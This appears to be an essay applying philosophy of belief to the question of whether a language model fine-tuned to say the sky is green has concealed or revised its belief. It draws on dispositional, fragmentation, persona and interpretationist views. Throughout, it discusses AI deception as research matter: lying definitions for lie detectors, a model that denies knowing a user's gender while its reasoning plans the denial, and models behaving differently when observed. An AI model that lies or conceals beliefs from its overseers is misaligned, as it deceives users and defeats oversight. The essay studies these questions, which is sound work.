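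The computer example suggests that "in between" is best understood as shorthand for a list of dispositions. The term rules out a yes or a no about whether the model has the belief, so a team that needs a model that is certainly lying can't use this one. But without the list, the term barely helps predict what the model will do next. Here the dispositions follow a simple pattern, in which the model treats the sky as green when the sky's color is the topic and as blue when it needs the color for something else. Schwitzgebel asks for this kind of description and names several common patterns in people. For example, a driver may know exactly when to turn into her driveway without being able to put it into words.

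The best short description depends on the listener's purpose. Parents choosing a chatbot for a child could reasonably say that the model thinks the sky is green, while a theater that uses it to order paint could reasonably say that it thinks the sky is blue. Schwitzgebel says that in such cases the subject's state stays the same and only the best way to describe it changes. Some philosophers go further and make belief itself relative to a context or a fragment of the mind.

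### How much a trained assertion counts

Assertion fine-tuning directly changes one disposition, the tendency to say "green" when asked. On Schwitzgebel's account, that disposition is one part of a large pattern, and the question is how much it counts relative to the rest. If believing were only a disposition to assert, as a few philosophers have been tempted to say, the training would be enough to produce the belief.

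The philosophers Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler give sincere judgment priority. They think belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, so Juliet believes in equality and her other reactions are only habits and associations. Her assertion counts for them because she examined the evidence and would presumably change her mind if the evidence changed. The sky model answers "green" because its trainer rewarded that answer, and the measurements don't affect its answer. By Gendler's standard, "green" is therefore a habit and not the model's belief, even though the model asserts it.

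David Hunter gives priority to conduct, so he holds that Juliet believes what her behavior implies, even though she rejects it. Schwitzgebel says he would lean this way too if he had to choose, because her students and colleagues mostly have to deal with her conduct. But he thinks both her judgments and her habits count, because habits also respond to evidence, and people often use reasons to defend judgments they reached in other ways. The argument from conduct is weaker for a chatbot. Juliet seldom lectures on race, but answering questions may be most of what a chatbot does, so its direct answers make up a larger share of its conduct than her statements of belief do of hers.

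Assertion would outweigh inference if it came with the other dispositions that normally accompany a sincere claim. The model would have to defend "green" with reasons, use it in its own work, and hesitate when it met contrary evidence. Inference would outweigh assertion if the model gave the trained answer only to a narrow set of questions. Schwitzgebel discusses Gendler's example of a man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground, and agrees that the man still believes the floor will hold, because the trembling is a narrow exception to dispositions that otherwise fit the belief. A model that said "green" only in wordings close to its training examples would likewise still believe "blue". The model in the table is a harder case because it also says "green" in French and argues with users.

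### Objections to the stereotype account

One worry is that the choice of dispositions is arbitrary. Schwitzgebel says that, roughly, the greater the proportion of the stereotypical dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the better the belief fits. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, asks how anyone could measure a proportion if the list of dispositions has no end. Suppose researchers ask the sky model 1,000 reworded versions of the direct question and get "green" every time, then set it 50 indirect tasks and get "blue" every time. The model is about 95 percent of the way to believing "green" if every result counts equally, but exactly halfway if the two kinds of test have equal weight.

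Schwitzgebel replies that people agree well enough on the central dispositions, just as they agree on what a typical chair is like, and that the purpose of the question settles much of the rest. This is reasonable for everyday talk, but an experimenter also needs to avoid choosing the tests that give the desired result. One remedy is to fix the list of tests in advance, using a fact that nobody has altered. Researchers could record which tasks depend on the model's belief that lemons are yellow, and then check how many of the corresponding tasks about the sky the model does as if the sky were green. Choosing the tasks would still take judgment, but that judgment would no longer depend on the result for the sky.

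Rowbottom's main proposal is that in-between cases are ordinary degrees of belief that change with context. Let D(p, B) be a person's degree of belief in p on background information B. There is nothing inconsistent in having

D(p, B₁) = 1 and D(p, B₂) = 0,

so a person may be certain of p in one situation and certain that it is false in another. Degrees of belief may also shift for reasons other than evidence, such as mood. On this proposal, the sky model has a high degree of belief in "green" during a direct question and a low one during the kite task.

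Schwitzgebel objects that if belief shifts between situations, we can't describe a person's overall attitude. It is unclear, for example, what Juliet believes about racial equality while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about it. She could also undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion, and then she would seem to have both attitudes at once. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, answers that her degree of belief may have a definite value on the lawn and change only when something triggers it, such as meeting a black student. Apparent conflicts at one moment may be fluctuations too fast to detect. He claims only that shifting is a serious possibility in such cases, and he allows that other explanations may be right for some of them.

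Fast fluctuations are easier to investigate in a model because researchers can rerun it repeatedly on the same text. They could ask it to name the sky's color and pick a kite in the same reply, then vary the order. If it said "green" and "the blue kite" in either order, and wherever they interrupted it, its degree of belief would have to change with each type of question. A list of those degrees would contain almost the same information as Schwitzgebel's list of dispositions. Rowbottom also points out that degrees of belief can themselves be dispositions, such as dispositions to accept certain bets, which brings the two views even closer.

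He has another example, based on Ryle's skater. A man tells himself that the ice is thin and skates warily, but warns nobody because he would enjoy seeing someone fall through. His dispositions are mixed, yet there seems to be a further truth, that he is sure the ice is thin. Schwitzgebel's excusing conditions deal with this case, because the man's malice explains his silence and the rest of his dispositions fit the belief.

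Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, make the more basic objection that Schwitzgebel mistakes the effects of a belief for the belief itself. What people do with a belief depends on everything else they think and want. Most people who believed that a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates believed it and drank. They admit that some beliefs have typical effects, as when people who think it is raining take an umbrella, but argue that this depends on the widely shared wish to stay dry. The belief that it is 6:30 a.m. may send one person back to sleep and another to the station, and the belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena has hardly any typical effects. They compare the stereotype account to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various kinds of transport.

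Schwitzgebel can accept that beliefs have effects only in combination with other mental states. He never tried to define belief without mentioning those states, so his conditionals can include what the person wants. He can also say that the Napoleon belief involves many cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that Napoleon died on an island. But this reply makes the stereotype depend heavily on what the claim implies, and Moore and Botterill would say that the content then determines which dispositions belong to the stereotype.

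Their criticism is strongest on the in-between cases, which they think involve several different mechanisms. A person may have stored a name but be unable to access it, hold two contradictory beliefs, or have a conscious belief that conflicts with a state in some unconscious subsystem. The sky model's profile could likewise come from a stored "blue" that direct questions fail to reach, from two stored answers, or from an intact "blue" that a reflex overrides. The difference matters to an engineer because each might need a different repair. Schwitzgebel doesn't oppose looking for such mechanisms. He compares them to the brain processes behind extraversion, which explain why someone is an extravert but are not themselves extraversion.

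The two sides are closer than they sound on the sky model's overall belief, because Moore and Botterill also accept that there may be no clear-cut answer at the level of the whole person. They differ more sharply over the thorough concealer, which always picks the green kite but which a representationalist can still identify by its internal state. Leaving consciousness aside, the dispositionalist's answer depends on whether "blue" would guide what the model does under any condition, however rare. If it would, the model has a disposition that counts toward concealment, even if nobody ever triggers it. If it wouldn't, the dispositionalist has no ground for saying that the model still believes "blue".

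### Behavior as the first evidence

Someone can think that beliefs are internal states and still give priority to behavior as evidence. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't establish what a model believes by examining its internals alone. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. In the sense introduced by the philosopher Michael Bratman, accepting a claim means treating it as a good enough basis for action without necessarily believing it. A lawyer might accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent. Like beliefs, acceptances guide behavior, are somewhat consistent with each other and occur across many topics, so a representation could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions without being a belief.

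The sky model might accept "green" for the purpose of answering users. Friedman and Duede note that philosophers separate acceptance from belief by varying the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances change with the practical stakes. A probe that sorts statements into true and false is too coarse to detect this difference. For the same reason, they doubt that a probe could reveal beliefs that vary with context.

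They propose starting with a model's behavior in many settings, varying four things: its training and standing instructions, the wording of prompts, the tools it can use, and the text already in its context window. For example, they cite Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for their opinions on issues such as banning single-use plastics and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted after the models had read about or debated the issue.

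Friedman and Duede also recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Rewording the question about the sky's color is not a severe test of whether the sky model believes "green", because a model with only a broad reflex to say "green" would also pass. The paint order is a more severe test, since a model with only a trained answer would probably order blue.

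This argument supports behavioral testing, but it doesn't show that belief consists of dispositions. Friedman and Duede largely set aside the question of whether models have mental states, and they expect work on internals to remain useful. They also don't show by experiment that probes fail to separate belief from acceptance, and researchers could read a probe while varying the stakes and the evidence. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioral tests have a weakness too, since a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. It might order green paint in a test and blue paint for a real theater.

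## The view that the answer is relative to a context, a fragment or a persona

Suppose the sky model orders green paint in a test and blue paint for a real theater. Perhaps in the first situation it believes the sky is green, in the second it believes the sky is blue, and there is no further fact about what it believes in general. Philosophers developed this idea to explain how a sane person can have contradictory beliefs.

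In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis describes how he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These claims can't all be true. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, yet Lewis did not believe everything. He explained this by saying that his beliefs came in fragments, bodies of information that guide a person in some situations and not in others. He never used all three claims in the same situation until he noticed the conflict. He then concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

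Andy Egan argued in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that fragmentation can be good for people, because the mistakes of an unreliable way of forming beliefs do less harm when they stay in one fragment. Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), treat fragmentation as a hypothesis about memory, on which people keep their beliefs in many separate stores rather than a single connected web. A mind like this could hold the same belief in two stores, and losing it from one would not remove it from the other. Assertion fine-tuning might similarly remove a belief from one of a model's stores and leave it in another, since the training examples are all questions about the sky and none are paint orders. But the psychological evidence concerns people, and a network's weights are used for many subjects at once, so researchers would have to show that a model has separate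 stores.

### An access table for the sky

In *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo use an access table to describe a fragmented mind. The table pairs each task or prompt with the information available for it. In one of their examples, someone who can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" may agree at once that "dreamt" is one. She has the information when she checks a suggestion but not when she tries to come up with the word herself. A list of what she knows would leave out this difference.

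Here is an invented access table for the sky model, before and after its fine-tuning.

| Task or prompt | Available before | Available after |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks what color the sky is | The sky is blue | The sky is green |
| A user insists that the sky is blue | The sky is blue | The sky is green |
| Picking the kite that is harder to spot | The sky is blue | The sky is blue |
| Writing code that draws a landscape at noon | The sky is blue | The sky is blue |
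| Continuing an encyclopedia article on the atmosphere | The sky is blue | The sky is blue |

The table resembles Schwitzgebel's list of dispositions, but its entries list the information that guides the model, not the model's behavior. The model's answers alone are not enough to fill it in. When a user asks what color the sky is, one model might say "green" because it has the information "the sky is green" available. Another might have "the sky is blue" available but say "green" because it also has a rule against saying that the sky is blue.

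In this format, there is no single answer to whether the model has hidden its belief or changed it. In the final column, "It believes that the sky is green" is true in the rows for direct questions and arguing users, and false in the other three. Belief revision is a change along a row, so it has happened in two of the five rows. If the model had only a conditioned reflex, the entry for the direct question would be blank, because the model would produce the word "green" without using any information about the sky.

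When a model suppresses a belief, it states one thing in one row while another row holds the contrary information. But the table above also fits a model whose belief changed for conversations about the sky and stayed the same for everything else. To show concealment, we would need a further row for something the model does while it is saying "green", such as inventing a cover story for a suspicious user. If "the sky is blue" guides that task, the model is using the old belief while denying it, but if "the sky is green" guides it, the model has a new belief that applies only in a narrow range of contexts.

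On this view, a general statement about what the model believes is true when the rows agree, as they presumably do on whether Paris is the capital of France. When they disagree, only statements about particular rows are true.

### Whose belief it is

When we write an access table for a person, all the rows clearly belong to one believer. This is less clear for a language model, which can hold thousands of conversations at once and write in many different voices. Suppose Ann asks the sky model what color the sky is, and it says "green". In a separate conversation, Ben orders paint for a backdrop, and the model chooses light blue. Carla asks the question and orders the paint in one conversation, and gets both answers.

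Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that beliefs belong to the authors whom a model imitates. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each written by a single author, without labeling the authors. Of the articles the network produced, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 percent with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's activations with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89 percent of the time.

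The network as a whole has no consistent opinion about the world of this encyclopedia, but it can write like somebody who does. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a model trained on the writing of people who disagree to have beliefs of its own, and that beliefs exist only for the individual authors it models in a given context. On this account, Ann talked to a simulated speaker who believes the sky is green, and Ben to one who believes it is blue. Carla's speaker resembles an O-type author. But the argument is weaker for the sky than for most subjects, because the people who wrote the training text almost all agree about the sky's color. A network could predict that text well by assuming that every author thinks the sky is blue unless the context suggests otherwise, and that assumption comes close to a belief of the whole network.

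Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a related account. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a network learns during its initial training to simulate many characters, or personas, each with its own apparent beliefs and manner, and that later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They say it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the network itself, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do with characters in a novel. They also think each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give that answer.

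A character who says the sky is green might be joking, following orders or sincerely mistaken. On Marks and colleagues' model, the effect of the fine-tuning depends on which of these characters the Assistant comes to resemble. The Assistant is suppressing a belief if it has become a character who knows the sky is blue, and has revised its belief if it has become one who really thinks the sky is green. In either case the network could still represent the truth. Marks and colleagues compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have written the mistake on purpose or may share it. If the network is like the author who knows better, the Assistant can sincerely believe the sky is green while the network still represents it as blue and uses this when generating other text. None of the four states describes both the Assistant and the network, because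 each state assumes a single believer.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does. In one view they discuss, the network has no aims of its own and runs a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it. In another, some agent in the network plays the Assistant for its own purposes. If so, Ann's Assistant might be sincere while the agent playing it was not. Marks and colleagues don't think the observations they review give much evidence for or against either view.

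Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare three candidates for the believer. The simplest is the virtual instance, which is the model as it operates in one conversation, regardless of which computers run it. They favor it over the model as a whole because the network's internal states connect the parts of a conversation but do not pass between conversations. The network processes each word using stored results from earlier words. For example, when asked to write a line that rhymes with "grab it", a Claude model represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, and this representation shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. On the virtual instance view, Ann and Ben talked to two believers, and neither contradicted itself. Carla talked to one believer with inconsistent information, which was in the same position as Lewis in Princeton.

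The other two candidates define minds in terms of personas, which Beckmann and Butlin take to be stable, recognizable sets of dispositions that we can interpret as characters. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. If the persona changes partway through, a second mind begins. On the model-persona view, a mind consists of all the mechanisms that produce a given persona, so the same mind appears in every conversation where the persona does.

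A small experiment tested how a persona persists, using Qwen 3 32B in a conversation that had led it to describe itself as conscious. The researchers edited the stored activations from the model's earlier replies, moving them about 15 percent toward the Assistant persona. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that the model's current character depends partly on its stored activations, not only on the text of the conversation.

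The persona views have different implications for the sky example depending on how much the fine-tuning changed the model. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from shallower roles, and say a model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. A model that differs from the Assistant only about the sky has probably not acquired a new persona. In that case, the instance-persona view agrees with the virtual instance view about all three users. If the fine-tuning instead created a different character who appears whenever somebody mentions the sky, the instance-persona view implies that Carla talked to two consistent minds in turn.

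On the model-persona view, Ann, Ben and Carla all talked to the same mind, so it has contradictory beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case in which two users tell the same persona conflicting news. They reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the different beliefs. That reply doesn't work in the sky case, because Ann and Ben gave the model no evidence about the sky's color. A defender of the view has to accept that the mind is inconsistent or say that one of its answers is insincere.

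The philosopher David Chalmers tries to separate these questions from whether models have beliefs at all. He says a system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behavior, under a suitable method of interpretation, as that of something that believes P, whether or not it really believes anything. The Simons Foundation's abstract for his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents and identifies them with what he calls threads, which are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation.

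On this account, Ann's thread quasi-believes that the sky is green, as long as the rest of her conversation fits, and Ben's quasi-believes that it is blue. Chalmers accepts that models have no quasi-beliefs on subjects where their behavior is too inconsistent, so Carla's thread may have none about the sky. The concept lets researchers ask whether a model is hiding something without first deciding whether a network can believe anything. But it also makes quasi-beliefs easy to have. A blog post, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), points out that one could say ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, quasi-desires to know more about its users. A model with only a reflex to say "green" would likewise seem to quasi-believe that the sky is green in any conversation made up of direct questions.

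Chalmers's account and the virtual instance view give different answers when an operator changes models in the middle of a conversation. Suppose Carla asks the original model what color the sky is, and it answers "blue". The operator then switches to the fine-tuned model, which answers "green" when she asks again. For Chalmers, she has talked to one quasi-agent whose answer changed. Beckmann and Butlin argue that she has talked to two minds, because the new network can't use the old one's stored states and has to build its own from the transcript. On their account, neither of the two has changed its view.

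### Two definitions of a lie

Researchers who build lie detectors have to decide which rows of the table count. Under the definition that Cooney and colleagues adopt, a model lies only if it believes its statement to be false in the context where it makes it. They note that some earlier studies count a statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context. Let B(c) be the information that guides the model in context c. When the model says in context c that the sky is green, the statement is

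- a lie on the same-context definition if B(c) includes "the sky is not green"
- a lie on the any-context definition if B(d) includes "the sky is not green" for at least one context d, which may or may not be c

The access table above lists "the sky is green" as the information available to the model when it answers a direct question. The model's answer to Ann is therefore not a lie under the same-context definition, but it is a lie under the any-context definition, because "the sky is blue" guides the model when it picks a kite.

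The choice of definition affects how researchers score a detector. Suppose the model answers "green" to 100 direct questions, and the detector reports no lies. The detector is right all 100 times under the same-context definition, but has missed 100 lies under the any-context definition. A low score under the any-context definition might therefore mean either that the detector is poor or that there was nothing to detect when the model answered. Cooney and colleagues chose the same-context definition so that detectors could look for the signal associated with lying itself.

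The any-context and same-context definitions of lying each give bad results in some cases. Suppose Lewis had told a visitor that Nassau Street ran east to west. Another fragment of his beliefs placed the street parallel to a railroad running north to south, so he would have been lying under the any-context definition, although he had only made a mistake. Under the same-context definition, a model that acts on a fact everywhere except when someone asks about it could count as honest when it denies that fact. Its denials would still mislead anyone who relied on them to predict what it would do.

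The definitions agree about the model that Cooney and colleagues tested on French translation. It treats its user as female when translating but denies knowing her gender when she asks. Its reasoning before the denial includes a statement that it knows the user is female and should deny it. The belief and the denial therefore occur in the same context, and the denial is a lie on both definitions, provided that the written reasoning reflects what guides the answer. Cooney and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence is circular in one respect. Anyone who shows that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie, so detectors can be tested only on models whose lies somebody can already detect.

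### How finely to divide the contexts

The relative view explains why a model's answers might differ, but it can explain any set of answers. Suppose researchers give the sky model 20 tasks that each show whether it treats the sky as green or blue. There are 1,048,576 possible patterns of results. If every task has its own fragment, the answers are sincere in every pattern, so calling the model sincere does not help predict what it will do. No statement could be a lie on the same-context definition either, because the context would shrink to the statement itself and the model would count as believing whatever it had just written.

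One remedy is for researchers to divide the tasks before seeing the results, for example by assigning tasks about the sky to one fragment and all other tasks to another. If they expect the same answer throughout each fragment, only four patterns of results fit, and a mixed result within either group would count against the division. But passing this test would show only that the division predicts behavior, because a model concealing its belief about the sky could produce the same pattern as a model with two fragments.

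Researchers can separate these cases by repeating Herrmann and Levinstein's editing test on every task, this time changing the represented color from blue to orange. If the kite, the landscape code and the encyclopedia article all change to match, the model uses the same information for all three, and there is no reason to give each its own fragment. When asked directly, a concealing model would still answer "green", but its cover story might now hide a belief that the sky is orange. If the edit did not change how the model handled direct questions, this would favor a separate fragment or a reflex.

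Transfer between contexts is further evidence. Researchers could train the model to describe the sky as orange only in encyclopedia articles, then check whether its paint orders changed too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran a similar test with historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 characters, and chose false claims that each character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible "ether". The training raised the probe reading for these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The model stood by the claims 14 percent of the time when challenged, and used them in its reasoning on other questions 35 percent of the time.

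Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model broadly malicious. In the malicious models, probe readings for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. These models defended the false claims in the tests 56 percent of the time and reasoned from them 82 percent of the time. So it is reasonable to treat the historical beliefs as mostly confined to the role, and the malicious models' beliefs as too widespread to belong to one context. The comparison isn't exact, because the false claims differed, and the researchers acknowledge that their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

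A probe's reading may also depend on which character the model is playing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a model could represent information as factual early in a conversation and as not factual later, or the reverse, while general knowledge mostly stayed the same. If a probe indicates that a model represents "the sky is green" as true, that result might therefore apply only to the character the model is playing at that point.

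Personas could also limit how finely we divide the contexts. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model's possible characters fall into a small number of regions, which it tends to settle into and stay in. If so, the boundaries between believers depend on the network, not the researcher. The evidence is limited, and they name only three candidate regions, one of which is the Assistant. But if the Assistant gives all of the sky model's answers, we can't use these boundaries to assign the conflicting answers to different believers.

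Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself within a single reply. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user that it was incorrect, and then said that it was correct after all. Marks and colleagues suggest that there is one character, which the network portrays badly because it has a strong tendency to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. This is a better explanation than a separate, sincere believer for each sentence, because it predicts the same mistake on other easy sums and the alternative makes no predictions.

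Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, give a more general reason not to posit extra believers. They consider two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard who answers every question with a philosophical speech. Attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard helps predict the game, but Keeling and Street deny that the characters have minds, because the players' minds alone give a simpler and more robust explanation. They think characters in conversations with language models may be different, and that we may need to attribute minds to them to predict what they do.

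For the sky model, the same reasoning counts against a separate believer for each task. We could explain all of its answers with one believer that has the information "blue" and gives a different answer when users ask about the sky, or with two fragments, one for conversations about the sky and one for everything else. Neither explanation is much simpler. To choose between them, we would have to know whether "blue" still plays any part in the model's processing when it tells Ann that the sky is green.

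## The view that there may be no fact to find

Checking whether "blue" still plays a part in the sky model's processing would settle what the model believes only if belief depends on that processing. Interpretationists, including the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, think that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behavior. Dennett adds that two conflicting sets of beliefs might make equally good sense of the same system. If that were true of the sky model, there would be no fact about whether it had hidden its belief or changed it, and more evidence would not settle the question.

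### Belief as the best explanation of behavior

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three criteria for a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. Its predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing, since we can only tell that it wants this by seeing it fall. Explaining a friend's trip to a café by her desire for coffee does much better, because it also leads us to expect that she will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow. Physics could in principle give more accurate predictions of her movements, but nobody could do the calculation.

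An explanation can be bad even if people find it convincing. Lederman and Mahowald say it would be a mistake to credit ELIZA with beliefs after chatting to it for an hour, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its errors better. They think interpretationists have a reasonable case that current language models do have beliefs. Describing a model as a next-word predictor may be accurate, but it is a hard way to work out how the model will handle a math problem. Some of a model's output may not fit any belief, just as people's shivering and slips of the tongue don't.

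Schwitzgebel also starts from behavior, but he compares a system with the stereotype for one belief at a time, whereas an interpretationist has to assign beliefs and desires together. For example, the answer "green" is evidence that the model believes the answer is green only if it wants to tell the truth. The same answer fits a belief that the answer is blue if the model wants to please its trainer.

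According to Curry's *Interpretivism and norms* (2020), Davidson thinks the best interpretation is the one that makes the believer most intelligible as a rational agent, while Dennett thinks it is the one that usefully predicts the most behavior. Davidson's standard seems to favor the view that the sky model is suppressing a belief that the sky is blue, provided that we can find a motive for the suppression. That belief fits with the model's statements that air scatters blue light and that the sky and the grass differ in color, whereas a belief that the sky is green contradicts them. Dennett's standard depends more on what the interpreter needs to predict. Someone who only asks the model direct questions can predict its answers well by supposing that it believes the sky is green.

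### Rival interpretations that fit equally well

Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate starts from a linguist who can observe only how the speakers of an unknown language behave. Quine argued that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict over some sentences, and that neither would be the right one. The blog post *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his attack on the picture of meanings as exhibits in a museum, with words as their labels. The idea that an engineer could look up what a network believes about the sky in its store of beliefs is similar.

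Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, points out that indeterminacy of translation has awkward consequences for belief. We normally suppose that people who sincerely agree to a sentence believe what it means. If one translation manual translates the sentence as something true and another as something false, and neither manual is the right one, there seems to be no fact about which of the two claims the speaker believes.

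A follower of Quine could even suggest that since its fine-tuning the sky model has used "green" to mean blue in sentences about the sky. The model would be neither lying nor mistaken, and its paint orders and choice of kite would make sense. But the model also contradicts users who tell it that the sky is blue, so this interpreter would have to retranslate "blue" as well, and then explain why the model attributes the sky's color to scattered blue light.

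Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to patterns in noisy data. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, but some dots have been changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A description such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" is shorter, unless there are too many exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. More than one pattern can pass this test. One person might use a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a complicated pattern with few, and both could make money by betting on the next dot.

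Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions. Brown might expect her to kill herself when Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat his failure as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Over the long run their records might be equally good, with no pattern in the failures that either could use to improve. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact would then show which of them had described her real beliefs. He doesn't think every interpretation can survive, because some need more and more far-fetched excuses, such as that Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil and so didn't believe the gun was loaded.

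Davidson accepted Quine's thesis but thought it was harmless. He compared rival translations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this is a poor comparison because two interpreters of the same person can disagree about what that person will do. "The model is hiding blue" and "the model believes green" also seem to differ by more than a choice of scale, since the model is lying on the first description and sincere on the second.

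### Two observers who agree about everything else

Curry argues that this kind of indeterminacy is much more common than Dennett supposes. His example is a Catholic parishioner who goes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but says in Bible study that she is not so sure about Easter. Her priest and deacon agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. The deacon takes her words at face value and says she doesn't believe in the resurrection. The priest regards taking part in church life as the surest sign of belief, and says she does.

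On Curry's account, each of them is right relative to his own model of what believing in the resurrection involves. He compares this to a raspberry that looks dull red to a person and a more vivid red to a black bear, and neither sees it wrongly. One model may be more useful for predicting or counseling the parishioner, but that doesn't make the other man's description false. The parishioner's own opinion doesn't settle the matter either, because Curry thinks people have no direct access to their beliefs. He expects such disagreements to be unusual, since people in the same culture learn to attribute beliefs in similar ways.

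Most functionalists, who identify a belief by the job an internal state does, would reply that there is a single fact here, even if it is complicated. For example, the parishioner might have a credence of 0.55 in the resurrection, or one fragment that accepts it and another that rejects it. Curry replies by distinguishing the beliefs people attribute to one another in everyday life from the internal states cognitive scientists study, and claims that only the everyday beliefs are indeterminate.

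If Curry's argument applies to the sky model, a tester who judges belief by what the model tells customers and a researcher who judges it by what the model does in other tasks could both be right. But Curry also says there is an objective fact about what the parishioner believes relative to each man's model. So researchers who choose their criteria for belief before testing the sky model can still get an answer, as long as they say which criteria they used. The argument mainly rules out a verdict that holds regardless of what anyone means by "believes".

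### When the desires are unknown

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply Dennett's approach to language models. They say that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us work out the third. If we know a dog is hungry and it walks past a bowl, we can guess that it doesn't know there is food inside. The inference works because we are fairly sure what animals want. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations.

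We have no such list of drives for language models, and researchers disagree about whether the models have any. One candidate is minimizing the training loss, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal wants to maximize its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about. So when the sky model outputs "green", we can observe the action, but we haven't established a belief or a desire that would explain it.

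A model's actions are also hard to separate from its speech. The best evidence that people are lying is that they act against what they say. A chatbot that only writes text can contradict itself, but it isn't obvious which statement shows what it believes. The sky model's answer to the kite question is also text. An order for blue paint, placed through a real purchasing system, is better evidence, and Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act like this. Even then, an experimenter who changes the situation to test a belief may change the belief itself, or lead the model to treat the test as role-play.

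These are reasons why we may not know whether a model is hiding a belief or has changed it, and Smith and colleagues mostly present them that way. They call attribution difficult at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst. They also conclude that strategic deception should be identifiable in principle in AI systems, as it is in intelligent animals. We could more easily infer a model's beliefs if we learned what it wants or gave it more ways to act.

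Yet Smith and colleagues also adopt a pragmatic definition, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as having that belief. If two attributions predicted the same behavior in every possible situation, this definition would imply that there was no fact about which was right. A representationalist would say that one might still be right about the internal states. Smith and colleagues' argument would therefore establish indeterminacy only if the attributions did predict the same behavior in every possible situation, and only behavior counted. They show neither, and in a footnote they allow that an explicit internal representation might be sufficient for belief, though not necessary.

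### A tie in one equation

A toy model makes it easier to see when a tie would survive. Let b be the sky model's credence that the sky is green, and let s be a trained bonus for saying so. Suppose that the log-odds of answering "green" rather than "blue" are

5(2b − 1) + s.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's, so zero means the two answers are equally likely. The term 5(2b − 1) represents the model's tendency to say what it believes, and s represents a desire to say "green" whatever it believes.

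Suppose b is 0.05 and s is 0 before fine-tuning. The log-odds are then −4.5, and the model says "green" about 1.1 percent of the time. If training raises the log-odds by 9, to 4.5, the model will say it 98.9 percent of the time. Training can do this by raising b to 0.95, which is revision, or by leaving b alone and raising s to 9, which is suppression. Any other pair for which 10b + s = 9.5, such as b = 0.5 and s = 4.5, gives the same log-odds, so direct answers can't distinguish these cases. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns a similar gap between rewarded behavior and the policy behind it.

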